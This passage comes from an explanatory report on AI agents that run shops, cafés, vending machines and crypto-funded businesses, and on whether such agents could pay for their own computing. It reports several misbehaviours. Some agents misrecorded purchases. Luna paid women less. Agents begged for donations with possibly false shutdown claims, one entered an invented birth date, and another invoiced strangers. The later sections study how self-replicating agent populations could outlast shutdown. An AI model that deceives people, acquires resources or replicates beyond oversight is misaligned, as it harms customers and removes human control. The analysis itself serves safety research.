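Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' own simulation, suggests otherwise. Its designers think a good human strategy would earn about four times as much as the best model had by September. Both claims could be true. An office refrigerator has a limited number of customers and little room to grow, so a very good shopkeeper might earn only slightly more than an adequate one. In that case Petersson is right about the machine, but the result is weak evidence about businesses where skill matters more. He made a similar point at a *Fortune* conference, where he told an audience member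 that agents do better the simpler the operation is.

Petersson also said the company's businesses have no human decision-makers. But people still do the physical work, and a small machine may not earn enough to pay for much of their time. Two hours of restocking a week at $20 an hour would cost about $170 a month.

A test at *Fortune* magazine shows what the agents could and couldn't do by June 2026. Around 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, then tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior staff, and it refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.

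### A café with too many tomatoes

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm where human baristas made the coffee and Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, was in charge. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Futurism reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers.

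Mona did better than Saul, which had expired logins and blocked cards. Suppliers and officials were willing to deal with Mona, presumably because a real company backed it.

The daily ordering went badly. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Put in Charge of Stockholm Café Struggles*. It often ordered too much bread or missed the bakery's deadline, and on some days the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison (2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

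The café had a budget of just over $21,000. Within about a month it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Some of the budget must have gone on one-time opening costs.

After two months, the café had made about $9,000 in sales and paid suppliers roughly $15,000. Only about $3,300 of the sales came in the second month, perhaps because there was less press coverage by then. Cafés usually aim to spend around a third of their sales on ingredients, which would have been $3,000. Even if half of the supplier payments went on equipment and opening stock, the café spent more than twice that amount on ingredients, and it still had to pay wages, rent and inference.

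Andon Labs later changed the model that ran the café. In September the company said the café was still losing money but that each better model had brought a clear improvement. It gave no figures for this.

### A shop with more inference than sales

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in the same month. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the shop's name, logo, stock and opening hours, and hired a mural painter. It also advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired them, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. Early on, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely.

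The founders were right. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months, the shop had sold 800 items for around $25,000 and used about $26,000 of inference. The average item brought in about $31.25 and cost about $32.50 in inference, on top of what Luna had paid for it. About $62,000 of the budget remained. A visitor in mid-September saw $60,000 displayed on the shop's screens.

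Those screens almost certainly leave something out. If all the sales went back into the budget, Luna had spent at most $63,000. Four months' rent at $7,500 a month is $30,000, and two full-time clerks on San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost another $26,000 over the same period. With inference, the total comes to $82,000 before buying any stock. Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately, and the true loss is probably more than $14,000 a month, rather than the $9,500 that the balance suggests.

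The shop sells about $6,250 a month. Inference alone costs it about $6,500, which may be close to the wage of a human manager. But the shop would need far more customers even if inference were free. If its stock costs half of what it sells for, it would have to sell about $41,000 a month to cover rent, wages and inference, or about $28,000 without inference.

Luna's choices explain some of the gap. In April the shop had no sign, empty front windows and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna didn't want price tags and expected customers to pick up a telephone and ask it for prices. The clerks ignored this and labelled the goods themselves. One book with a printed price of $25 had a new price of $48. By September, Luna still hadn't obtained a permit for the shop's sign and awning, though Mona had obtained a permit in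 Stockholm.

A reporter for SFGate, a local news site, found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a soda, so he had to order it from Luna by phone, and Luna first misheard the drink as "lollipops". Slashdot also reports that the clerk told another magazine he almost seems to be running the shop himself, with an AI keeping a checklist.

One of Luna's better ideas was to take goods from local artists and traders and host craft evenings, which the shop now does. The clerk introduces interested people, and Luna negotiates the terms. If Luna takes these goods on consignment, paying the maker only after a sale, the shop risks much less of its own money on stock.

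The shop is also a weak test of how much an agent could earn, because its owner isn't mainly trying to make money from it. Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so it can sell what it learns even if the shop fails. "We're not pushing sales," the shop's lead clerk said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An owner who needed the income might have changed the stock months ago or closed the shop.

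### The rule that Luna forgot

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The logs show that the decision depended heavily on people. Without their involvement, it might have been a sign of real independence, since owners often keep dismissal decisions for themselves.

Luna had written a staff handbook with an attendance policy. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the policy and took no further action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "we had to remind her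 to act".

Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Because of the delay, the shop paid for hours that nobody worked. The intervention makes the episode poor evidence that Luna could run the shop alone.

Luna also asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening. The post describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices and schedules, most of them without human input.

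Andon Labs also has to answer for Luna's mistakes. Luna paid the two women it hired $2 an hour less than the one man, and attributed the difference to his greater retail experience, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). If either woman made a legal claim, it would be against Andon Labs as the employer.

### Buying businesses that already have customers

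Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought businesses that already had customers, so it didn't have to find the first ones. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business and is still 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third is too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures before the launch in November.

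Doubling a business's revenue within months would be impressive for a human manager too, and it beats Skyfall's July goal of doubling revenue in six months. But revenue can grow while profit falls. If a business's revenue went from $2,000 a month to $4,554, it would have risen by 127.7%. If Skyfall had spent another $3,000 a month on advertising and inference to achieve this, it would be $446 a month worse off.

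The percentages also don't show how large each business was. If the one that grew started at $1,000 a month and the one that shrank started at $50,000, their combined monthly revenue would have fallen by $223. Nobody knows how either would have done under its previous owner, and a small software business can double its sales because of one large customer.

The purchase price matters as well. Skyfall had planned to spend up to $1 million on a business. A business bought for $300,000 would need to make $2,500 a month after all its costs to earn back its price in ten years.

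A human owner sets Steve's direction and approves the most important decisions. This is normal in a company, but it means Steve doesn't earn, buy resources and reinvest without human help, however good its results are. Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners or by a few staff and contractors, and it reportedly planned to give any workers a generous payment to leave. If Steve can replace those people at a lower cost, it could make money for its owner even if it couldn't survive alone.

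Steve did solve one problem without obvious outside help. Two of its agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the necessary access. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes, a small example of what Qu and colleagues call self-adaptation. There is still reason for caution, because human players did several times better at Skyfall's own simulator, a theme-park game, than the leading models in late 2025.

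### Which faults better models fixed

Simulations give the clearest evidence that newer models help, because the task stays the same while the model changes. When Andon Labs began building the original Vending-Bench in late 2024, models had trouble carrying out a series of connected actions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that somebody had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the test's human baseline.

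Some faults in the real businesses also became less common. The second phase of Project Vend had fewer sales below cost, though this was partly due to tools and procedures. Agents also seem to have become harder to trick, since Vendo rejected a forged letter six months after the *Journal*'s reporters had emptied Claudius's machine. But Vendo dealt with only 25 people for a short time, and some of its caution may have come from new instructions.

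Memory remained a problem in every version. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a business produces far more than that in a few months. An agent therefore keeps notes, but they help only if it checks them. Claudius brought back discounts it had just abolished, Vendo lost orders, and Luna forgot its own handbook. A better model might search its notes more often, but a simple procedure might work just as well, such as checking the attendance policy each time someone arrives late.

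Agents also kept making mistakes about physical things, as Mona did with the eggs. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Staff on site catch such errors at little cost, but a business without staff would have to pay for them.

Other weaknesses have little to do with the model. Even with a more intelligent model, Luna would still owe $7,500 a month in rent and need someone to open the shop and staff the counter. An online business avoids most of these costs, so it is a better candidate for the full loop than a shop, provided it can get customers.

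None of these businesses passes the test on costs or the test on rescue. Luna and Mona did much of their own buying, but Andon Labs provided their funds and chose the models they ran on. The office machines' customers spent real money, but they worked at AI companies and often treated the machine as a game, so it is debatable whether the machines pass the test on outsiders. The test on duration can't be applied to a loss-making business, because there is no profit to check.

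| Business | Period covered | Revenue | Costs counted | Capital and accounts | Human labour | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month, 2025 | No total given | Stock | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Supplying and restocking | Outsiders, arguably |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months, 2025 | $2,649 partway through a quarter | Stock; inference not mentioned | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Paying suppliers, deliveries, restocking | Outsiders, arguably; duration |
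| Andon Café | Two months, 2026 | About $9,000 | About $15,000 to suppliers | Andon Labs | Baristas | Outsiders; buying in part |
| Andon Market | About four months, 2026 | About $25,000 | About $26,000 of inference, plus part of the other costs | Andon Labs | Clerks, and managers who review decisions | Outsiders; buying in part |
| Steve-001 | Up to November 2026 | Up 127.7% at one business, down 3% at another | None given | Skyfall AI | An owner who approves key decisions | Outsiders, probably |

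## Has any agent paid for its own computing?

Nobody has shown an AI agent paying for its own computing from sales over a long period. The strongest candidate is Botto, an art project that has sold pictures since 2021 and has probably earned far more than its computing costs. But people choose which pictures it sells and maintain its servers. Most of the other candidates have relied on gifts, token sales or their owners' deposits.

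Paying for computing is an easier test than earning, buying resources and reinvesting without human help, because an agent can pass it while people do the rest of the work.

### Software that was meant to rent its own servers

The idea of a program paying for its own computing is older than language models. In 2011 a forum user called julz described programs that would sell services for bitcoin and rent servers with the proceeds, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*. That December, *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) gave the example of a file-hosting service whose customers would pay in advance for each day of storage and each byte downloaded. If a customer's balance stayed below zero too long, the service would delete the file. It would pay for its own hosting and, when it had money to spare, rent a second server and install a copy of itself there.

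Maxwell saw that such a program wouldn't be clever enough to find new hosting companies, so he proposed that it buy the knowledge from people. Anyone could offer a script for setting up a copy at a new host, along with more than enough money to launch it. The parent program would test the copy, send it some customers and, if it did well, repay the investor with interest. An investor whose script didn't work would lose their money, so the program wouldn't need to judge the offers. A company later took the name Storj and sells online storage, but people run it.

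Students at Delft University of Technology tried to build something similar for Tribler, the university's anonymous file-sharing software. Tribler relies on exit nodes, servers that fetch files from the ordinary file-sharing network for users who want to stay hidden. *Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, van den Berg and Boodt, 2016) describes a program that would run an exit node, earn credit for the data it carried, sell the credit for bitcoin and use the bitcoin to buy its next server.

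Parts of this worked in a first version, which used bitcoin already in a wallet to buy a server and then installed itself there. It ordered by filling in web forms, because the students found no host that both accepted bitcoin and let software place orders directly. Some hosts blocked the students' internet address. One test server used six times its data allowance, and the host of another shut it down within a day over copyright.

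The students never tested the whole cycle. Money for the trial of the second version arrived late, and one host changed its website, which broke the program's ordering process. The market where the program was supposed to sell its credit wasn't ready. Bakker and colleagues also admit that the credit had no proven value, and that sales would work only because another bot from the same project would buy it with bitcoin.

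The next group of students built a new version of the program, which *PlebNet* (Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer, 2017) calls a "botnet for good", and a tool for buying servers from several hosts. The project later became Tribler's *Dollynator*. It still includes a bot that buys credit when there are too few buyers, and its list of future work includes finding other income, such as donations. When the exit nodes needed more capacity, the lab itself paid for 14.4 petabytes of bandwidth, according to TechNadu's *Tribler Lab Pays in Bitcoin to Buy 14.4 Petabytes of Bandwidth*.

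Delft's newest version has run only in simulation, connected to imitations of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026, *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*). Hosting cost €98 a month per copy. Every twelve hours, each copy decided whether to extend its lease, start another copy or, if it was nearly out of money, send the rest to the richest copy it could find.

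In the first run, the program had €10,000 and no income. It grew to 33 copies within 25 days, and the last copy shut down on day 153. A single copy could have run on the same money for more than eight years.

In the second run, the copies received an invented income set at ten times their rent, though about half of the payments never arrived. The population survived for 510 days, until the computer running the simulation crashed. So the program can buy its own servers if it has money. Finding customers would be harder, because storage on this network costs about €241 per terabyte each month, roughly ten times the commercial rate. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave it to later work to determine who would pay.

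A language model could fix several of the earlier programs' problems, but it doesn't create demand for the service. It can read an order page that has changed, and it can find a new host without buying a script from an investor.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

In 2024, headlines called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. The researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot from an open model, and it posts jokes and musings on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

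Truth Terminal's money came from gifts. The investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to its wallet in July 2024, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. That autumn someone created a token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and the bot received nearly two million GOAT as a gift (Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*) before the price soared.

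In a conversation quoted by the Daily Dot, the bot listed "getting more compute" second among its plans for Andreessen's money, after improving itself and ahead of launching a token, making films and planting forests. But it couldn't carry out any of these plans alone. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot can only produce text and memes, and Ayrey said that its wallet was "managed by me" until he could transfer it to a trust or similar body. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey also decided to sell the bot's holding of another token, Fartcoin, to pay for the bot's future.

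Andreessen's gift alone would pay for just over a year of inference at the hourly rate in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial. Truth Terminal may therefore never run short of computing, even if it earns nothing.

Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, tried to keep humans from holding its agents' keys by running the agents in sealed processors of the kind *The Agent Economy* proposes. Each agent was supposed to launch a token and pay for its computing with the proceeds. If the token did well, the agent could produce offspring. If not, it was meant to shut down.

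This is a stronger case than Truth Terminal in terms of who controls the money, but the money still came from token speculators rather than customers.

### Botto and its voters

Botto has a much stronger claim, because it sells art that people want to own. The German artist Mario Klingemann and a group of software developers launched it in October 2021. Its software generates many images and puts several hundred of them to a vote each week. The winner becomes a digital collectible, which Botto sells at auction. By late 2024 its works had sold for more than $5 million.

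The voters are people who hold Botto's token. They choose which picture goes on sale, and their votes train the software to predict which images people will like. They also vote on themes and on how the project is run. Some of the sales money goes to the voters as a reward for taking part, and some goes to a treasury that pays for the project's upkeep.

Generating images is cheap, so $5 million would cover the computing many times over. Botto probably also passes the test on duration, since it has made sales over several years. Whether it passes the test on outsiders is less clear, because a bidder who also holds the token can gain from the publicity around a high price. But many of the buyers seem to be ordinary collectors, and Sotheby's has auctioned Botto's work.

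Botto fails the test on rescue every week, because people must choose a picture before it can sell one. A language model could presumably choose instead, and the pictures might be nearly as good, but the voters are also Botto's audience and publicity, so replacing them might cost it more in sales than it saved in rewards. Developers also maintain the software and deal with auction houses. Botto is therefore best seen as a small arts organisation in which software makes the pictures.

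### "If it cannot pay, it stops existing"

Conway Research's Automaton, which Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is the best-known attempt to make a language model pay for itself. Whoever starts one gives it a name and a first instruction. The software then creates a wallet, uses it to get access to Conway Cloud, and begins a loop of thinking, acting and observing. It can use stablecoins to rent servers, buy inference and register domain names.

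The automaton's behaviour depends on its balance:

| Tier | What the automaton does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the best models and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because its balance is zero |

Suppose an automaton starts with $100 and spends $10 a day. At $50 it enters the second tier and spends $4 a day, and at $10 it enters the third and spends $1 a day. Without any sales, it lasts 25 days instead of 10. (Conway Research doesn't give these figures, which are only for illustration.)

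The extra time is useful if customers are slow to arrive. But for most of that time, the automaton thinks less often and uses a weaker model, just when it most needs a better idea. An agent whose plan isn't working might be wiser to spend its last $50 on a few days of the best model available.

An automaton's death is also less final than the slogan suggests, because the software includes a command that lets the creator add money (the example is $5). An automaton that has run for months may therefore have relied on top-ups, so its age alone is not evidence of earnings.

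In an interview two days after the launch, Wen said that thousands of automatons were running and checking for new versions of their software, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said their demand for servers was so high that $1,000 of credit ran out within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

This shows that many people started automatons, but not that the automatons were earning anything, because each one begins with its creator's money. If a thousand people put in $50 each, their automatons can buy $50,000 of computing before making a sale. The credit cards are also a reason for doubt. If the automatons were paying full price for their servers, Wen should have been able to pay the bills with their stablecoins, unless the money took time to reach his bank. If they were paying less, he was subsidising them.

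Wen wouldn't say which ways of making money were working, comparing the automatons to traders, who don't reveal a profitable strategy. He did mention selling software subscriptions and betting on Polymarket, a prediction market. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups.

Owners of automatons that bet have a fair reason for secrecy. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so an owner who published a winning automaton's wallet would also reveal its bets. Secrecy is much harder to justify for an automaton that sells subscriptions, because it needs a public website anyway.

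A profitable automaton would be unusually easy to verify. Each automaton registers its wallet in the ERC-8004 register on Base, so anyone with the address could compare its payments from strangers with its payments for computing, leaving out the creator's top-ups. They would also need to check that the strangers weren't linked wallets. No automaton seems to have passed such a check in the ten months since the launch. Xiong and colleagues found tiny payments for registered agents on Base, which isn't encouraging either.

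### A platform that publishes its agents' spending

A similar platform, build or die, gives better figures. Its agents also have wallets on Base and stop when their money runs out, though an owner has 24 hours to rescue them. They sell small services to other programs over x402, mostly for a cent per request.

build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most by April. All were 37 days old. Together they had woken 3,268 times and spent $51.73 on inference and infrastructure. The most popular service on the site, which tracks transfers between blockchains, had received 32 requests, so it had earned 32 cents. The agent behind it had spent $6.96 and would have needed nearly 700 requests to break even.

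The agents' total revenue isn't listed, but it can be estimated from their deposits. Each deposit is $15 plus a few cents, and for the three agents whose requests are also listed, the extra cents match the number of requests almost exactly. If the same holds for the other five, the eight agents earned $1.02 in total, or about two cents for every dollar they spent.

The platform nevertheless answers "Yes — and many do" to the question of whether agents can earn money, and adds that agents that cover their costs can live indefinitely. None of the eight agents was close to covering its costs. At their average rate of spending, $15 would last about 86 days.

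These figures are more useful than most because the platform chose the agents by spending rather than performance. However, the identical ages and deposits suggest that a single owner set up all eight, perhaps the platform itself as a demonstration. An owner with more at stake might have sold something better than cryptocurrency data, which is often free elsewhere.

### What hobbyists' logs report

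Many people have given an agent a small budget and published what happened. These accounts are weak evidence because the agents often write them, nobody checks the figures, and most of them also advertise something for sale.

samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day for inference. The agent earned its $50 in the second week by building a bot for a client. After that it sold nothing. Two publishing sites closed its accounts without explanation, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another never sent it any work. The cost is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably the budget rather than the actual bill.

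The agent kept working anyway, writing 45 articles and building a website where agents can comment on one another's writing. The site had two members. A human freelancer would probably have looked for another job by then, but the agent had less reason to stop because somebody renewed its budget every day whether or not it earned anything.

Tiamat's *Building an Autonomous AI Agent That Runs 24/7* reports on a much cheaper agent that had run 5,400 cycles for $36 and earned $0.24. Its costs were 150 times its revenue, yet the post calls it better than break-even and describes its runway as "infinite". The $36 also excludes the rented server. The $0.24 may not have come from a customer, since the post later gives getting a first paying customer as the goal.

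In *30 days building with clawdbot*, the owner of an agent called Claw hoped to cover overheads of $411 a month. The two of them started at least a dozen projects, including a marketing agency and an email campaign to 2,373 insurance agents. They made one sale, for $47.

| Agent | Period | Recorded costs | Revenue | How long the revenue would cover the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents on build or die | 37 days | $51.73 | About $1.02 | About 18 hours |
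| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 | 40 hours |
| Tiamat | 5,400 cycles | $36 | $0.24 | Under an hour |
| Claw | 30 days | $411 | $47 | About 3 days |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 60, so expensive models alone don't explain why the agents failed. Tiamat earned almost nothing even though its inference cost less than a cent per cycle. As in Bottleneck Labs' trials, the problem was a lack of buyers.

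### The agent that bought a computer

One of these experiments did reach its goal. Benny B's *I gave my AI agent $50* (2026) describes how an agent named Earendel set out to earn $750 for a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. On 18 February it released a free collection of prompts for AI models, invited people to pay what they liked, and made $3.55 that day. Its owner then wrote about the experiment on Reddit, where more than 200,000 people saw the post.

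Earendel added a second collection on the third day, priced at $12 or more. By the fifth day it had earned just over $25. It then received several large payments, including one of $150 and one of $185, and by the end of the week it had made $880.30 from 26 sales.

Earendel wrote the prompts, designed the products and built the website. The owner set up its software, solved the tests that websites use to block bots, approved its posts on X and ordered the Mac Mini. Benny B's account leaves out the cost of inference, and the Mac Mini doesn't remove that cost unless Earendel switches to a model small enough to run on it. So Earendel earned enough to buy the Mac Mini, but the account doesn't show that it paid for its own computing.

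The owner's Reddit post probably did more to attract customers than anything Earendel did. The size of the payments also suggests that buyers weren't paying mainly for prompts. If all 26 buyers had paid $12, Earendel would have earned $312, less than half its target. Benny B says people were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF".

### Paying for the novelty

Novelty income is money that people pay because the seller is an AI, or because they like the story of an AI trying to support itself. It is real money from outsiders, and earning it is honest if the story is true. A customer who pays $150 for a $12 document to help Earendel get its computer arguably got what they wanted.

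But an agent would find it hard to live on money earned from its story. Earendel's $880 would cover samiopenlife's $30 a day for 29 days, so an agent with those costs would need a success of this size every month. The fiftieth agent to buy its own computer probably can't attract the 200,000 readers that the first can. Botto shows that interest can last for years, but it sells art, and art buyers have always paid for who made a picture and how, whereas few people care who wrote their permit report.

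Several agents have tried to make money from their own story. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an agent called Tally that had $100 and 60 days to make $10,000. It was selling a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On the second day, it had had 24 visitors by evening and no sales. It would have to sell 257 copies to reach its target, which would take more than 6,400 visitors if 4% of them bought one.

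Tally's log also records no spending in those two days, although a language model ran several times a day. Someone else must have paid for the inference.

Tally found that another AI had been publicly offering similar guides for sale for about 200 days, and its website still showed no revenue. A seller that has not run a profitable agent has little basis for advising others on how to do it.

The best advertised results often come from people who sell the hardware. In *How Our AI Agent Generated €76K in Revenue in 49 Days*, Alexandrov credits the revenue to an agent that does much of his company's marketing. The company makes a €549 box for running agents, so €76,000 is the price of about 138 boxes. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of the hardware, and people designed and built the product the agent promoted.

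Successes like these reach far more readers than failures. Suppose 2,000 people each give an agent $50, and one agent in 200 makes back its money because a post about it becomes popular. Ten owners can then write about a profitable agent. The other 1,990 have together lost most or all of their $99,500. Readers who see only the ten success stories will think the experiment usually works.

Some failures still get reported, because a frank account of failure can also attract an audience. samiopenlife's post about losing $2,320 ends with a request that readers buy a $5 collection of essays. At that price the agent would have to sell six copies a day to pay for its inference. The unreported agents are probably the dull ones that ran for a week, sold nothing and stopped when their owners lost interest.

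Some profitable agents may also stay hidden, as Wen suggested. An owner whose agent had found a good niche would have good reason to keep quiet, since rivals could copy it within days. Public logs can't rule out such agents. But a hidden agent would still need customers, and most ways of getting paid require an account in a person's name, so its owner would probably have helped it at least once.

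Some agents have given up on selling and ask for donations instead. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that agents have been asking people for $20 and saying that they will be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children. Donations aren't revenue, and the shutdown claim may be false, because an owner who can afford to start an agent can usually afford another $20.

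## What would follow if an agent did support itself?

An AI agent soon stops running if nobody pays for it, because its requests to the model fail once the sponsor's card expires or the wallet is empty. This stops a harmful agent even if nobody has noticed the harm or found its server. An agent that covered its own costs would not have this limit, which is a large part of why safety researchers care whether agents can make money.

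Suppose the retired teacher with the sheet-music agent dies, and the agent has its own wallet and pays its own bills. It could go on selling for years. If it starts converting music that is still in copyright, a publisher can complain, but only the agent will read the complaint. Qu and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps buying what it needs after its operator loses interest or disappears. The teacher's agent would still be easy to stop, because it runs on one rented server and the hosting company can close the account.

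### One agent and a population

A population of copies is much harder to stop, because closing one account removes only one copy. According to Qu and colleagues, such a population lasts if new copies start faster than outsiders shut them down. A group of 100 copies that adds six a week and loses four to shutdowns will grow. This condition leaves out copies that go broke, although bankruptcy may well be more common than shutdown for agents that pay their own way.

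The permit agent would struggle to keep such a population going. Its surplus is $1 a day, so it needs 300 days to save the $300 in seed capital for a new copy. The population grows only if the average copy lasts longer than 300 days. An agent that spends its savings on copies never builds up a reserve, and with $300 it has a 61% chance of going broke at some point. The copies would also compete for the same stallholders, so the tenth would probably earn less than the first.

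Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They count an agent that runs out of computing budget as a loss, along with one that somebody detects or shuts down. If the agents work separately, the population changes in each round by

growth rate = κq − μ

Here q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add to the population succeeds, κ is the average number of agents it adds when it does, and μ is the share of existing agents lost each round. If κ is 1 and μ is 10%, the population grows only if q is above 10%, whatever its starting size. If q is 8%, a population of 100 falls to about 79 after twelve rounds, and if q is 12%, it rises to about 127.

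Population size does matter if the agents help one another. Suppose they make each attempt together, and the chance of success is 6% for ten agents, 10% for a hundred and 14% for a thousand. A population below a hundred will then shrink and a larger one will grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. So a safety test on ten agents can't show what a thousand would do.

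Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model that assumes computing and opportunities never become scarce. Agents that sell honest work would run short of customers quite early. Cooperation also did little for the simulated agents in *AI Agent Economics*, which lent one another credit but couldn't keep the whole group solvent.

### What selection would favour

Suppose a few thousand self-funding agents exist, with different owners and instructions. Those that earn more than they spend stay in business and can pay for copies, and the rest disappear. After a while, most of the surviving agents will have whatever habits bring in money, whether or not anyone intended them.

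For example, suppose 950 out of 1,000 agents do honest work and their number shrinks by 1% a month. The other 50 send strangers invoices for work nobody ordered, as the agent Quinn did, and their number grows by 10% a month. After 28 months, each group has about 720 agents, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

Qu and colleagues warn that a single agent trying to maximise steady revenue may also drift into illegal or borderline work because it pays better, even if the developer meant the agent for something harmless. They expect good safety training to make this less likely but not to prevent it.

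Selection would be stronger the more agents differ. In MMM-Bench, the agents running on Gemini entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and those running on Claude refused to. If a supplier requires a date of birth, the agent that lies gets the account. But this difference came from the models, and only a few companies make the strongest ones. An agent that rents its model can rewrite its own instructions but can't change the model's training, so a company that trains its model not to lie restrains every agent that runs on it. This restraint weakens if dishonest models earn more, because agents can switch to them.

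An agent can pass on its instructions, tools and notes word for word, so its copies inherit its habits very reliably. But a good month can come from luck, which copies don't inherit. If agents copy themselves after one good month, many will be copying a business that loses money on average. Selection would therefore work slowly wherever income varies a lot.

It also depends on slack, the surplus an agent can give up without going out of business. The sheet-music agent makes $750 a month, so it could lose $500 a month by refunding every unhappy customer and still survive. The permit agent would start losing money if honesty cost it more than $30 a month. Competition tends to reduce slack by pushing prices down to cost, so selection would probably be strongest in markets where agents can only just support themselves.

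The surplus also has to pay for copies, which it can't do if the developer keeps it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the two that benefit the developer to appear first. A developer with a shared wallet can decide which agents to copy, much as a farmer decides which animals to breed. The developer could favour honest agents, but if it looked only at revenue, it would copy much the same agents as would spread through market competition.

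Habits that earn money aren't necessarily harmful. Accurate reports bring good reviews, and fraud earns little where customers can get refunds and platforms close accounts quickly. The argument is most worrying for markets where cheating is cheap and hard to detect, such as those where faking a review costs a quarter of a cent.

### What METR estimated

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published the best-known analysis of a self-sustaining population in 2024. It found no decisive barrier to rogue agents, which no person controls, spreading on a large scale. METR estimated that they would have hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the money that criminals make from one common type of email fraud. At the hourly rate in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial, every $100 million would pay for a year of inference for about 2,000 agents.

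The 5% is an assumption, not a forecast. The money exists, but agents would have to take it from criminals who already compete for it, while banks and companies use AI to detect fraud. Honest work would earn far less. At the permit agent's surplus of $1 a day, about 274,000 agents would be needed to make $100 million a year. METR's scenario therefore depends much more on whether agents would commit crimes successfully than on whether they can run a small business.

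### Developers' thresholds and official tests

AI companies' safety policies give self-sustaining agents less prominence than they used to. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies tracked autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint", which meant that reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the abilities Anthropic had originally considered didn't justify those safeguards. The version that took effect in July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for replication or acquiring resources.

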